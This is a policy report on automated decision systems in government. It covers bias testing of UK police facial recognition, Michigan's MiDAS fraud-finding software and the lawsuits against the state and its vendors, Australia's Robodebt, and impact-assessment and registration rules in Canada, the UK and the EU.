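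Police forces across the UK also use software from a company called Cognitec to search the photographs in the Police National Database. The government commissioned an independent test of this software only in winter 2023, according to the summary, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. That was more than three years after the judges said they hoped every force planning to use live recognition would do all it reasonably could to check for bias. If the judgment was the main reason for the NeoFace study, it took much longer to have an effect on the Cognitec software, which was also in national use.

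For the NeoFace test, NEC wrote a program to NPL's specification that ran thousands of photo searches without an operator. This made the product easier to audit, but it is a small change to attribute to a court case. The software was also more accurate than an earlier version. It recognised 89 per cent of the people on the watchlist, up from about 72 per cent, and its false alerts had fallen from one in 1,000 passers-by to one in 6,000, even with a longer watchlist. But Roberts had told the court that NEC released an improved version about once a year, so the company would probably have made these improvements anyway. Customers could already adjust the threshold, and the test did not require NEC to reveal its training data.

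The police therefore did most of the adapting, by learning to use a control they already had. A later purchase put more direct pressure on vendors. The Home Office ran an open competition for a new national face-matching service and judged bidders partly on how their algorithms performed in its own tests. The French company Idemia won. A vendor that wants such a contract has a commercial reason to reduce errors, although the result of one competition doesn't show that any bidder changed its product to win.

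### The national database and a second live system

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) used the same volunteers and photographs to test the Cognitec software, which officers use to identify someone in a still image, such as a frame from a security camera. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database, but had difficulty with people who were not in it.

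At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a wrong candidate in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software still performed unequally. It found 98 per cent of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91 per cent of the white volunteers and 87 per cent of the Black volunteers, and these gaps were statistically significant.

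A wrong match in this kind of search mainly affects the person in the database, because an investigator may now study their picture as that of a possible suspect. NPL finished its report in October 2025, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, heard about the bias only in late November. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The government had commissioned the test itself, so a vendor's trade secret cannot explain the delay.

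In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory published *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, which tested a live system that scores faces on a different scale. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, Apollo 4 had a recognition rate of 89 per cent. It gave only seven false alerts against a list of 180,000 images, and three people set off all of them. The published rates imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven, on about half of her walks. A system with a very low average error rate can therefore still lead police to stop the same person repeatedly.

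At a threshold of 50, the results depended on the length of the watchlist. College of Policing guidance suggests keeping false alerts below one in 1,000 passers-by in most situations. With 18,000 images on the list, NPL expected a rate of about one in 375 for Black women, while none of the white volunteers had triggered a false alert. NPL judged the system not equitable at that setting. With 1,800 images, the system stayed within the guidance at the same threshold and passed. These estimates are rough because only ten volunteers triggered a false alert at that threshold. The police summary, Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, gives the favourable results at 55 and 63 but leaves out the failure at 50.

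Watchlists have grown since Bridges sued. South Wales Police could put no more than 2,000 images on a watchlist, a limit set by the contract, according to the force's own procedures. By 2022 the Metropolitan Police had used lists of close to 10,000. If a force lengthens its list without raising the match threshold, it will get more false alerts, even if the software passed an earlier test.

### Wider use and a planned statute

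Police now use the technology on a much larger scale. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police attached cameras to street furniture such as lampposts. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that police made 173 arrests and that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras. That is nearly the number of faces South Wales Police scanned in its first 50 deployments. The Metropolitan Police planned to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. In November it began a trial in which 100 officers carry handheld facial recognition devices, which Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised as intrusive scanning without consent.

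The police argue that the technology finds dangerous people whom officers would otherwise walk past. One of the Croydon arrests led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits facial recognition with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. In Croydon, the police made one arrest for about every 2,700 people who passed the cameras. The figures do not show how many of the 173 the police would have found anyway, but a wanted person who has avoided arrest for months is a plausible example of someone they would have missed without the cameras.

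Critics want the Metropolitan Police to stop using facial recognition until Parliament has legislated. SC Media reports that they cite possible racial bias and the case of a man police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Dadge's *Facial recognition policing* argues that accuracy is only one of several problems and also questions the role of private technology companies. A perfectly accurate system would answer the equality complaint in *Bridges*, but it would still scan everyone who passes, and someone would still have to decide who belongs on the watchlist. The Court of Appeal thought the intrusion on each passer-by was negligible when a marked van appeared for a day. Judges might not say the same of cameras on a route someone walks to work every morning.

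The government plans to put the rules into a statute. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, promises specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies. A single independent body would take over the existing oversight roles and could enforce standards, a power the Surveillance Camera Commissioner lacked when Bridges brought his case. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the Police Reform Bill would apply the framework in England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses. The present commissioner supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards. These could include a duty to test each new version of the software at the threshold and watchlist length a force uses, since a vendor that updates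 its model every year can make old test results obsolete.

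## Michigan's unemployment fraud system and the liability of vendors

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to accuse people of fraud, set their penalties and begin collecting the money, often before any official had examined the case. The great majority of these accusations were wrong. People who had been accused sued the state. Unlike Houston's teachers and Edward Bridges, some also sued the companies that had helped create the system.

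### From a data mismatch to a garnished wage

MiDAS was a rule-based system. The agency supplied "logic trees", or branching rules, and the software company FAST Enterprises programmed them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained how the software worked in its December 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, describing it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

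The process started when MiDAS found a mismatch between the wages an employer had reported and what a claimant had told the agency. Some mismatches came from income spreading, which divides a quarter's wages evenly across its 13 weeks. Suppose a cook earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and truthfully reports no income for the other eight. Income spreading treats the cook as having earned $500 every week, so the eight truthful reports look false. Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, received a notice saying that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks.

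MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants who used the agency's website had 10 days to answer, and those who used the mail had 14. Under the rules, failing to reply counted as deliberately deceiving the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant said that any mistake was unintentional. MiDAS had no way to assess intent, which a finding of fraud requires.

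Many of the questionnaires concerned benefits that had ended long before. Government Technology reports that the system reviewed cases dating back to 2007. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose name is on the lawsuit, had stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and she did not see it. Kristen Mendyk said hers went to her old address.

MiDAS usually made its fraud findings at night. It then sent two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the claimant, and the other accused the claimant of misleading the agency, but neither explained why the agency believed the claimant had done so on purpose. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. The agency sought $4,706 from Cole, or $362 for each of 13 weeks, plus a penalty of $18,824. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS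 issued a demand for payment with interest and then intercepted tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the claimant's wages. It collected $5,983.71 from Mendyk this way.

Procedural due process requires notice, which a rule-based system can give by identifying the suspected false report and the evidence for it. But Michigan law also required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. A program is not a representative, so software can't meet that requirement, however good its rules are.

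### How often the findings were wrong

Published error rates differ because the state reviewed different groups of cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covers the first review, and WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) covers a wider one eight months later. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a figure for appeals and attributes it to the state auditor.

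| Group of cases | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All cases flagged as fraud, late 2013 to mid-2015 | 53,633 cases | Michigan Public |
| Some of those cases, reviewed in 2016 | 93 per cent wrong | Michigan Public |
| More than 62,000 penalties that nobody had appealed, reviewed by August 2017 | About 44,000 reversed, or 70 per cent | WKAR |
| Cases that claimants appealed | Fraud upheld in 8 per cent | Open Minds |

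The 93 per cent figure is the best measure of MiDAS's error rate without human checks. The agency acknowledged that the system had falsely accused about 20,000 people while running this way, which suggests that the first review covered roughly 22,000 cases. Government Technology reports that the error rate was lower, though still significant, in about 28,000 other cases where staff had some involvement. The appeals figure is less reliable as a general error rate because people with a good defence are more likely to appeal.

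A reversal did not always mean that the person had reported everything correctly. Mendyk conceded she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. In a case like hers, the state may be entitled to recover the overpayment but not to impose a fraud penalty.

### How the agency responded

MiDAS cost $47 million, and a state report said it was designed to work without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). But the agency turned that function off in August 2015, after staff told the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month the US Department of Labor warned her that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff had searched the federal manuals and found no such limit. In November the department formally found that the practice had violated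 federal rules.

In a separate lawsuit against agency officials, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the automated findings. Michigan later outlawed fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer had identified. These changes restored an official's role in the decision. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency also awarded the consulting firm Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

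### Bauserman: the state has to pay

Grant Bauserman and two other claimants sued the agency for damages in Michigan's Court of Claims, which hears cases against the state. They alleged that it had violated the due process clause of the state constitution. The agency first argued that they had sued too late, because the six-month filing period began when they received their fraud notices. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 6–0 that the period began only when the state took their money, as WKAR (2019) reported. The ruling helped people who learned of the accusation from a missing tax refund. It also meant that people who had been accused but had lost no money had not yet suffered the harm the claim required.

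The state then argued that no law allowed people to claim damages for this kind of violation. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote for the majority that a right nobody can enforce is "a mere hope" (Michigan Public, 2022). About 40,000 workers were affected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).

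Under the ruling, damages are not available if the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch has already provided a remedy that the court considers adequate. But the Institute for Justice's *Implied Right of Action for Damages is Available in Michigan* notes that the state cannot claim governmental immunity. A legislature that wants to avoid such lawsuits therefore has a reason to create an adequate compensation scheme.

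The case ended in a $20 million settlement, which the Court of Claims approved in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency had turned off the automated findings. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of claimants at about 3,000, an average of about $6,700 each before any legal fees.

In May 2025 a judge approved a $55 million settlement in *Saunders*, another case against the agency, over unemployment claims filed since March 2020. More than 23,000 workers said that the agency had demanded repayment before determining whether they had appealed in time, or at all, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025). Much as in *Bauserman*, the complaint was that the agency collected money too early, but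 it did not depend on software having made the decision.

### Cahoo: can claimants sue the builders?

Cahoo and four others sued in federal court in 2017. Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute, allows damages claims against people and companies that violate constitutional rights while acting for a state, but not against the state itself. The claimants therefore sued agency staff and three contractors: FAST, the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions, and SAS, which produced Houston's teacher scores.

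The lawsuit began with twelve claims. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court allowed only the procedural due process claim to continue. The claimants said that the agency had ended people's right to benefits as soon as MiDAS found fraud, before any hearing. The judges held that if this was true, any reasonable official would have known it was unlawful.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan granted SAS's motion to dismiss in August 2020, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), but the ruling did not protect vendors in general. According to *BSP Wins Dismissal of Putative Class Action* (2020), by SAS's lawyers at BSP Law, the judge found that neither the company nor its software had played any part in the injuries.

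FAST and CSG similarly argued that the agency had set every policy and decided every case. Judge David Lawson rejected that argument in December 2020, holding that the injuries were still "fairly traceable" to both firms, which is enough to bring a federal lawsuit but not to win one. FAST had configured almost all of MiDAS and agreed to develop templates for its letters. Lawson found the question closer for CSG, because giving bad advice to someone who freely chooses to follow it does not normally make the adviser liable, but CSG had also managed the project.

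The evidence about CSG was mixed. CSG had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions, for an examiner to review, and that the questionnaire say clearly that it concerned fraud. The agency did neither. But CSG had also recommended income spreading for some cases, and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because doing so seemed too harsh. The state also relied on CSG's expertise for the tender, which required a system able to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention".

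In 2021 both firms asked Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan to rule for them without a trial. Under Section 1983, claimants must show that the violation would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the result was foreseeable. Lawson held that a jury could find both. He thought FAST's defence was stronger than the other firm's, since FAST might have had very little control over the agency's policies. But its employees had attended the design meetings, witnesses disagreed about whether those employees had helped write the forms, and FAST had promised a system that complied with state and federal law.

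FAST also said that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Private companies can use a good-faith defence if they relied on law that a court later overturned. Lawson found that FAST had not relied on any such law, and he did not accept the agency's instructions as a defence. Michigan law already required agency representatives to examine claims, and the Supreme Court had long required notice and a hearing.

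Winning these arguments did not bring the claimants close to compensation. In December 2020, Lawson had refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused, so the firms faced only five individual claims. In 2021 he dismissed Hyon Pak's claim because Pak had received and answered the older, clearer questionnaires.

In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit ended the case against the last two officials, Moffett-Massey and Stephen Geskey, in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The evidence now showed that none of the four remaining claimants had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had accused them after their benefits ended and sent notices months or years before it took any money. No earlier case clearly condemned that procedure,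 so the officials were immune. The court did not decide whether the forms were constitutional, and one judge dissented in part.

The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending at that point, more than six years after the lawsuit began, and no reported judgment has held either company liable. Lawson ruled that private firms cannot claim qualified immunity, so the officials' victory did not automatically end the claims against the companies. But it made those claims harder to win, because a jury would have to find a due process violation even though the claimants had received notices and had a chance to appeal before they lost money. *Cahoo* therefore established, in one trial court, only that a company may have to defend itself for building what a government ordered.

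### What a vendor gains from building in a check

Suppose a vendor could add a feature that stops collection whenever the post office returns a letter and sends the case to an examiner. The feature would cost $1 million to build and lower the risk of a $20 million court award from 30 to 5 per cent, saving an average of $5 million in awards. If the state pays all such awards, none of the saving goes to the vendor, which will build the feature only if the customer orders it or future buyers are likely to value it.

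An indemnity, a promise by one party to a contract to cover certain losses of the other, can change that. If the vendor promises to cover awards that result from the system's design, the $5 million saving goes to the vendor, and the feature is worth building. A liability cap, which limits what the vendor can owe, may remove that incentive. With a cap of $3 million, the vendor's average saving is only $750,000, less than the feature costs. If the cap is higher, vendors will charge more to cover the risk, and small vendors may not bid.

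The wording of the indemnity matters as much as the amount. Vendors often agree to cover claims arising from their own negligence or copyright infringement, but rarely those arising from the customer's policies. In Michigan the parties would have argued at length over which of these was at fault, because the agency owned the logic trees, FAST wrote the code and promised legal compliance, and CSG had advised both for and against parts of the design. A promise to comply with the law helps a state recover money only if the state can show that the vendor caused the breach.

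Immunities for contractors can also weaken the incentive. US federal contractors have a defence that state contractors such as FAST cannot automatically use. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter, the Supreme Court protected manufacturers from certain design claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product matched them, and the manufacturer had disclosed any dangers it knew about and the government did not. This rule encourages a vendor to warn its customer and get the design approved in writing, but gives it no reason to refuse a harmful design that the customer already understands. Lawson's approach encourages refusal, at least when the design is plainly unlawful.

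A good argument against making vendors liable for a policy the government chose is that officials answer to the legislature and the courts, while a software company has no authority to overrule them and may be wrong about the law. The state also has a strong incentive to order the $1 million feature if it expects to pay the $20 million. Michigan's agency did not act on that incentive. It received penalties of up to four times each overpayment within months, while the bill for damages came years later, after the officials in charge had left those jobs. The tender made matters worse, since a bidder who insisted on human review would not have been offering what the state asked for.

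### Tennessee and Australia

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, uses an eligibility system that Deloitte built. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a federal judge found that the state had unlawfully cut off people's health coverage and denied some people a fair hearing. The system sometimes failed to load the right data, put people in the wrong household, or did not check every ground on which they might qualify. The enrollees had sued the head of TennCare, not Deloitte, to make the state correct its procedures. Such a ruling can force an agency to order repairs, but the contract determines whether the vendor pays for them. Deloitte still won the contract to replace MiDAS after the lawsuit began in 2020.

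Australia's government made the income-spreading mistake on a larger scale. Under a scheme known as Robodebt, its welfare department took people's annual earnings from tax records, divided them by 26, and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. If a student earned A$13,000 in half a year of work and then claimed benefits for the other half, the department counted A$500 of income in every fortnight, including those when the student earned nothing. It then told people they owed money unless they could show otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

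The calculation used no machine learning, and anyone could check the arithmetic. It was unlawful because benefits depended on what a person actually earned each fortnight, which an average did not prove. The government conceded this in a test case in November 2019. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It agreed to refund what it had collected and pay A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million.

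The class action was against the Australian government, which had designed the scheme itself and could not recover the cost from a vendor. Bearing the whole cost did not make the government careful. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that debts based on averaging might have no legal basis. An indemnity from a software company would not have helped, because the unlawful part of the scheme was the government's own rule.

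## Impact assessments and public registers in Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Michigan's unemployment agency learned how often its MiDAS software was wrong only after using it to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. Canada's federal government wants departments to look for such problems before they start using a system. Departments must complete a questionnaire, publish the results and adopt safeguards that become stricter as the risk rises. The UK requires central government to describe its systems in a public register. The EU will require many public bodies to do the same and to assess their systems' effects on people's rights.

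### Which systems Canada's directive covers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is an instruction to departments, not a statute. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run, can penalise a department that ignores the directive, but the directive gives refused applicants no right to enforce it.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 institutions. It does not apply to the tax agency, the armed forces or national security systems, although the government asks departments to apply as much of it to national security systems as they safely can. The directive covers systems that a department built or bought after 1 April 2020, and older ones that it has significantly changed since.

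Within those limits, the directive covers any software that produces a score, summary or recommendation that an officer sees while deciding a case. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having an official sign each decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are solely automated.

The guide excludes software that only performs calculations or applies "straightforward criteria" from a law. The directive therefore covers sorting applications by complexity, using criteria the machine has worked out, but not sorting them by age and province. The exclusion might well have covered BOSCO, because the conditions for Spain's electricity discount were clear, even though Civio complained that the program misapplied them. Officials could also have described Australia's Robodebt as a calculation. An exclusion based on how simple a rule is will exempt software even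 when programmers have applied the rule wrongly.

Routine retraining brings an older system under the directive only if it significantly affects what the system does. French constitutional law is stricter about software that decides alone, requiring the authority to approve each change the algorithm makes to its own rules.

### The questionnaire and the four levels

A department completes the questionnaire when it begins designing a project and again before the system goes live, and publishes the second version. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data (55 points) and the effects of the decision (52) make up nearly two thirds of the total, while questions about the algorithm are worth only 15 points.

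Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department is reducing the risks, for example through consultation, data checks, audit trails and an appeal process. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of these points (62 or more) gets 15 per cent off its risk score. The final score is the number of risk points, less any 15 per cent deduction, divided by 169.

That percentage puts the system in one of four levels. The table shows the main differences between them in the directive's April 2023 text.

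| | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Explanation | General, published | Also to each person refused | Also to each person refused | Also to each person refused |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
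| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | An official | An official |
| Special approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At every impact level, departments must test for bias before launch, monitor the results, consult their lawyers and tell people how they can challenge a decision. Peer reviewers can be academics, researchers from non-profit groups or officials from another public body. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also allows outside vendors, so a department may pay one company to review another company's product.

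The Treasury Board revised the directive in June 2025. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for complying with Canadian AI rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems. The draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the four levels but proposed that a senior official approve systems at levels I and II as well, and that staff be able to override the software at every level.

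### Scoring a benefit-triage tool

Suppose a department buys a machine-learning tool that sorts disability benefit claims into "routine" and "complex". The department's answers add 12 risk points for the project, 9 for the system, 10 for the algorithm, 4 for the type of decision, 26 for impact and 30 for data, for a total of 91. The next table shows how small changes in the answers affect the level.

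| Situation | Risk points | Mitigation points | Final score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 91 | 61 | 53.8% | III |
| The department earns one more mitigation point | 91 | 62 | 45.8% | II |
| The vendor leaves the department unable to answer questions worth 7 risk points | 84 | 61 | 49.7% | II |

At level III an official must make the final decision on every claim, and the head of the department must approve the system. At level II the department could let the tool approve routine claims by itself, but would still need to get an expert review and explain each refusal.

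Here, one mitigation point removes almost 14 points of risk, and a department that knows the formula can see exactly when it needs one more. Any system of levels has boundaries, and rewarding safeguards is sensible in principle. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, warned that such scores can create risks of their own if people make errors or misread them.

The last row is more troubling because the secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. Some of the risk questions ask whether the algorithm can explain its results and whether it keeps learning while in use, which a buyer may be unable to answer without the vendor. A vendor that withholds this information can therefore make its product look safer than one from a vendor that shares it. The instruction has the opposite effect on the mitigation questions, where an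 unknown safeguard earns the fewest points. An expert reviewer might notice the gap, but it would make more sense to give an unknown risk the highest score.

Outsiders can still learn something useful from a published assessment. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model for finding Employment Insurance claims where a recalculation would not change the benefit, so that officers can work on other cases. Staff are to check a random sample of the claims the model sets aside. A journalist who reads this can ask how many errors the checks have found.

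### Canada's right to test a vendor's software

The directive affects vendors mainly through the department's software licence. Under the 2023 text, a department that uses proprietary software must obtain and keep every released version. The government must also have the right to access and test the software when a particular audit, investigation or court case requires it, and to bring in outside auditors. The law firm Osler's *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes these requirements for companies that sell to the government.

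Houston's school district had no comparable way to check the teacher scores it bought from SAS. A Canadian department could have had an auditor recalculate them, provided the contract also covered the data. But the right belongs to the government, and the auditors must protect what they see from unauthorised disclosure. A dismissed teacher would get an explanation but not the code. A vendor can therefore let the buyer audit its system while keeping its trade secrets from everyone else.

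The right also depends on which contract terms the vendor will accept. The secretariat's current guide to the questionnaire advises departments to ask their lawyers whether licences or trade secrets limit a department's ability to access and test a product. A department can realistically keep every version of a program installed on a government computer, but usually not of an LLM that the vendor runs on its own servers.

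The 2023 text went further for code the government owns, requiring departments to release it, with exceptions for highly classified data and anything that access-to-information law protects. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed dropping this requirement on the ground that no other federal source code has to be released. Less than a year later, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government there to hand over BOSCO's code.

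### The UK's recording standard

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that British public bodies fill in to describe an algorithmic tool. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than statute. The requirement also covers agencies and similar bodies that provide public services or regularly deal with the public. Councils and police forces may choose whether to use the template, so the police forces that scan faces in London and Cardiff do not have to publish a record.

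In the UK, a government body must publish a record for a tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that members of the public use directly. A chatbot on a government website can therefore need a record, whereas Canada's directive does not cover one that only points people to web pages.

The record starts with a short summary for general readers. A longer part covers the tool's purpose, how staff use its results, the type of model, the data, the risks and any impact assessments. If an outside supplier is involved, the department gives the supplier's name, company number and role. It also explains how it bought the product and what access the supplier has to government data. The standard does not require the supplier to release code, parameters or training data.

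Departments may withhold all or part of a record for reasons similar to those in freedom of information law, including national security, commercial confidentiality and the risk that people will use the details to cheat. That last reason could apply to most fraud detection tools, which are also among the systems most likely to harm innocent people. The Dutch government used the same argument to keep SyRI's warning signs secret. Publishing what a tool is for, who supplied it and how staff check its results would help a fraudster very little.

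### What the EU AI Act adds for public bodies

The AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. Its strictest rules are for high-risk systems, including many that help to decide who gets public benefits, a job or asylum. A benefits agency that wants to use one will have to do the following:

1. Check that the provider has registered the system in an EU database. If it has not, the agency may not use it.
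2. Carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. This describes how the agency will use the system and for how long, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it, and what the agency will do if things go wrong. The agency sends the results to the national regulator.
3. Register its own use of the system, with a summary of the assessment.
4. Give the job of overseeing the system to people with the training and authority to do it.
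5. Tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them and, if they ask, explain the part it played.

Police, migration and border authorities register in a section of the database that the public cannot see. Companies that deploy high-risk systems must also have human oversight, but most do not have to carry out the rights assessment or register their use. The assessment is still required for private firms that provide public services, lenders that score people's credit, and life and health insurers.

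The Act also requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its results and stop it. This gives the agency more control, but providers must meet the same requirement for private customers.

Agencies will wait longer for all this than they would have under the original Act. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved amendments on 16 June 2026, after sustained pressure from industry and concern that official guidance would not be ready in time. They came into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amending law is separate from the Digital Omnibus proposal on data protection.

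| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as benefits, hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The rule for older systems is stricter for government than for business. Suppose an employer and a benefits agency each start using a high-risk system in November 2027 and never significantly change its design. The employer's system can stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, but the agency and its vendor must comply by August 2030. A ministry that buys shortly before the new rules begin can therefore put off the rights assessment for almost three years, unless its own government or its contract requires one sooner.

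The amendments kept a less noticed duty for vendors to register any conclusion that a product meant for one of the listed uses is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow clerical task. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments to the AI Act* explains that these vendors will have to supply less information, leaving out the system's status and any copy of a certificate. The entry can alert outsiders that a vendor has classified its product as exempt from the strict rules.

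### What the EU model clauses ask of suppliers

An agency can put similar duties in its contracts now rather than wait until December 2027. The European Commission supports a set of model clauses for public buyers of AI, which grew out of terms that the city of Amsterdam drafted. A group of procurement experts updated the clauses in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter version for other systems.

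A supplier that signs the full version promises to manage risks throughout the contract, check the quality of its data, keep technical documents up to date, and build the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. It also agrees to help the agency explain individual results to the people affected, cooperate with audits, and let the agency put information about the system in a public register. Without that last promise, a confidentiality clause could stop the agency from publishing the information.

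The clauses are voluntary and do not form a complete contract, so the parties still have to settle matters such as price, liability and much of the intellectual property. A small city may have to drop the audit clause to get a popular product, while a national ministry may be able to insist on the clause. Once a vendor has signed, the buyer can enforce the terms without waiting for a regulator.

### How many systems the registers contain

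The British register filled slowly. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that it held only nine records, none of them from the Home Office or the welfare system. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, had listed more than 40 government tools when it launched its own register in 2023. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said the official register held 33 records in January 2025, and it has grown since.

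It is hard to say how many records there should have been. In a 2023 survey by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, 32 of 87 government bodies used AI, typically in one or two systems each. The standard also covers algorithms not usually considered AI, so the full number was probably well above 33.

The Netherlands did worse by this measure. Its national audit office found 433 AI systems in central government in 2024, but only 5 per cent were in the national algorithm register, where publication was not yet compulsory. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. This count is the most useful because auditors asked for the whole inventory and then compared it with the register.

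Outside researchers produced the first broad list of federal AI uses in Canada, which they say in The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* they built with the Public Law Project. The Canadian Press reported in April 2024 that they had found about 300 uses, while the government had published only 18 impact assessments. Most of the other uses may not have required an assessment, since many of the tools have nothing to do with decisions about individuals. But Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that departments are supposed to publish their assessments on the government's open data portal, and only some are there. The secretariat's 2024 review set a goal to "increase and verify" compliance and proposed that a senior official send the secretariat a signed summary before each system goes live.

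The government launched its own register on 28 November 2025 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. Some of the others may use no AI, so their absence does not by itself show non-compliance. About 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use, and 21 per cent used personal information. Almost a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used.

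### What agencies publish and what vendors reveal

Most of these duties fall on the public body. The table lists what the public can read and what the vendor must provide separately.

| Scheme | What the agency publishes | What the vendor must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian directive | The impact assessment, a general explanation and, from level II, an expert review or a summary of it | Copies of the software and access for testing, to the government and its auditors |
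| Canadian AI Register | Purpose, users, status, data sources and vendor | Nothing directly |
| UK standard | Purpose, use, model, data, risks and supplier | Nothing directly |
| EU AI Act | Its use of the system and a summary of the rights assessment | Basic details to the public, instructions to the buyer, technical files to regulators |
| EU model clauses | Details that the supplier has agreed to make public | Documents, explanations and access for audits, to the buyer |

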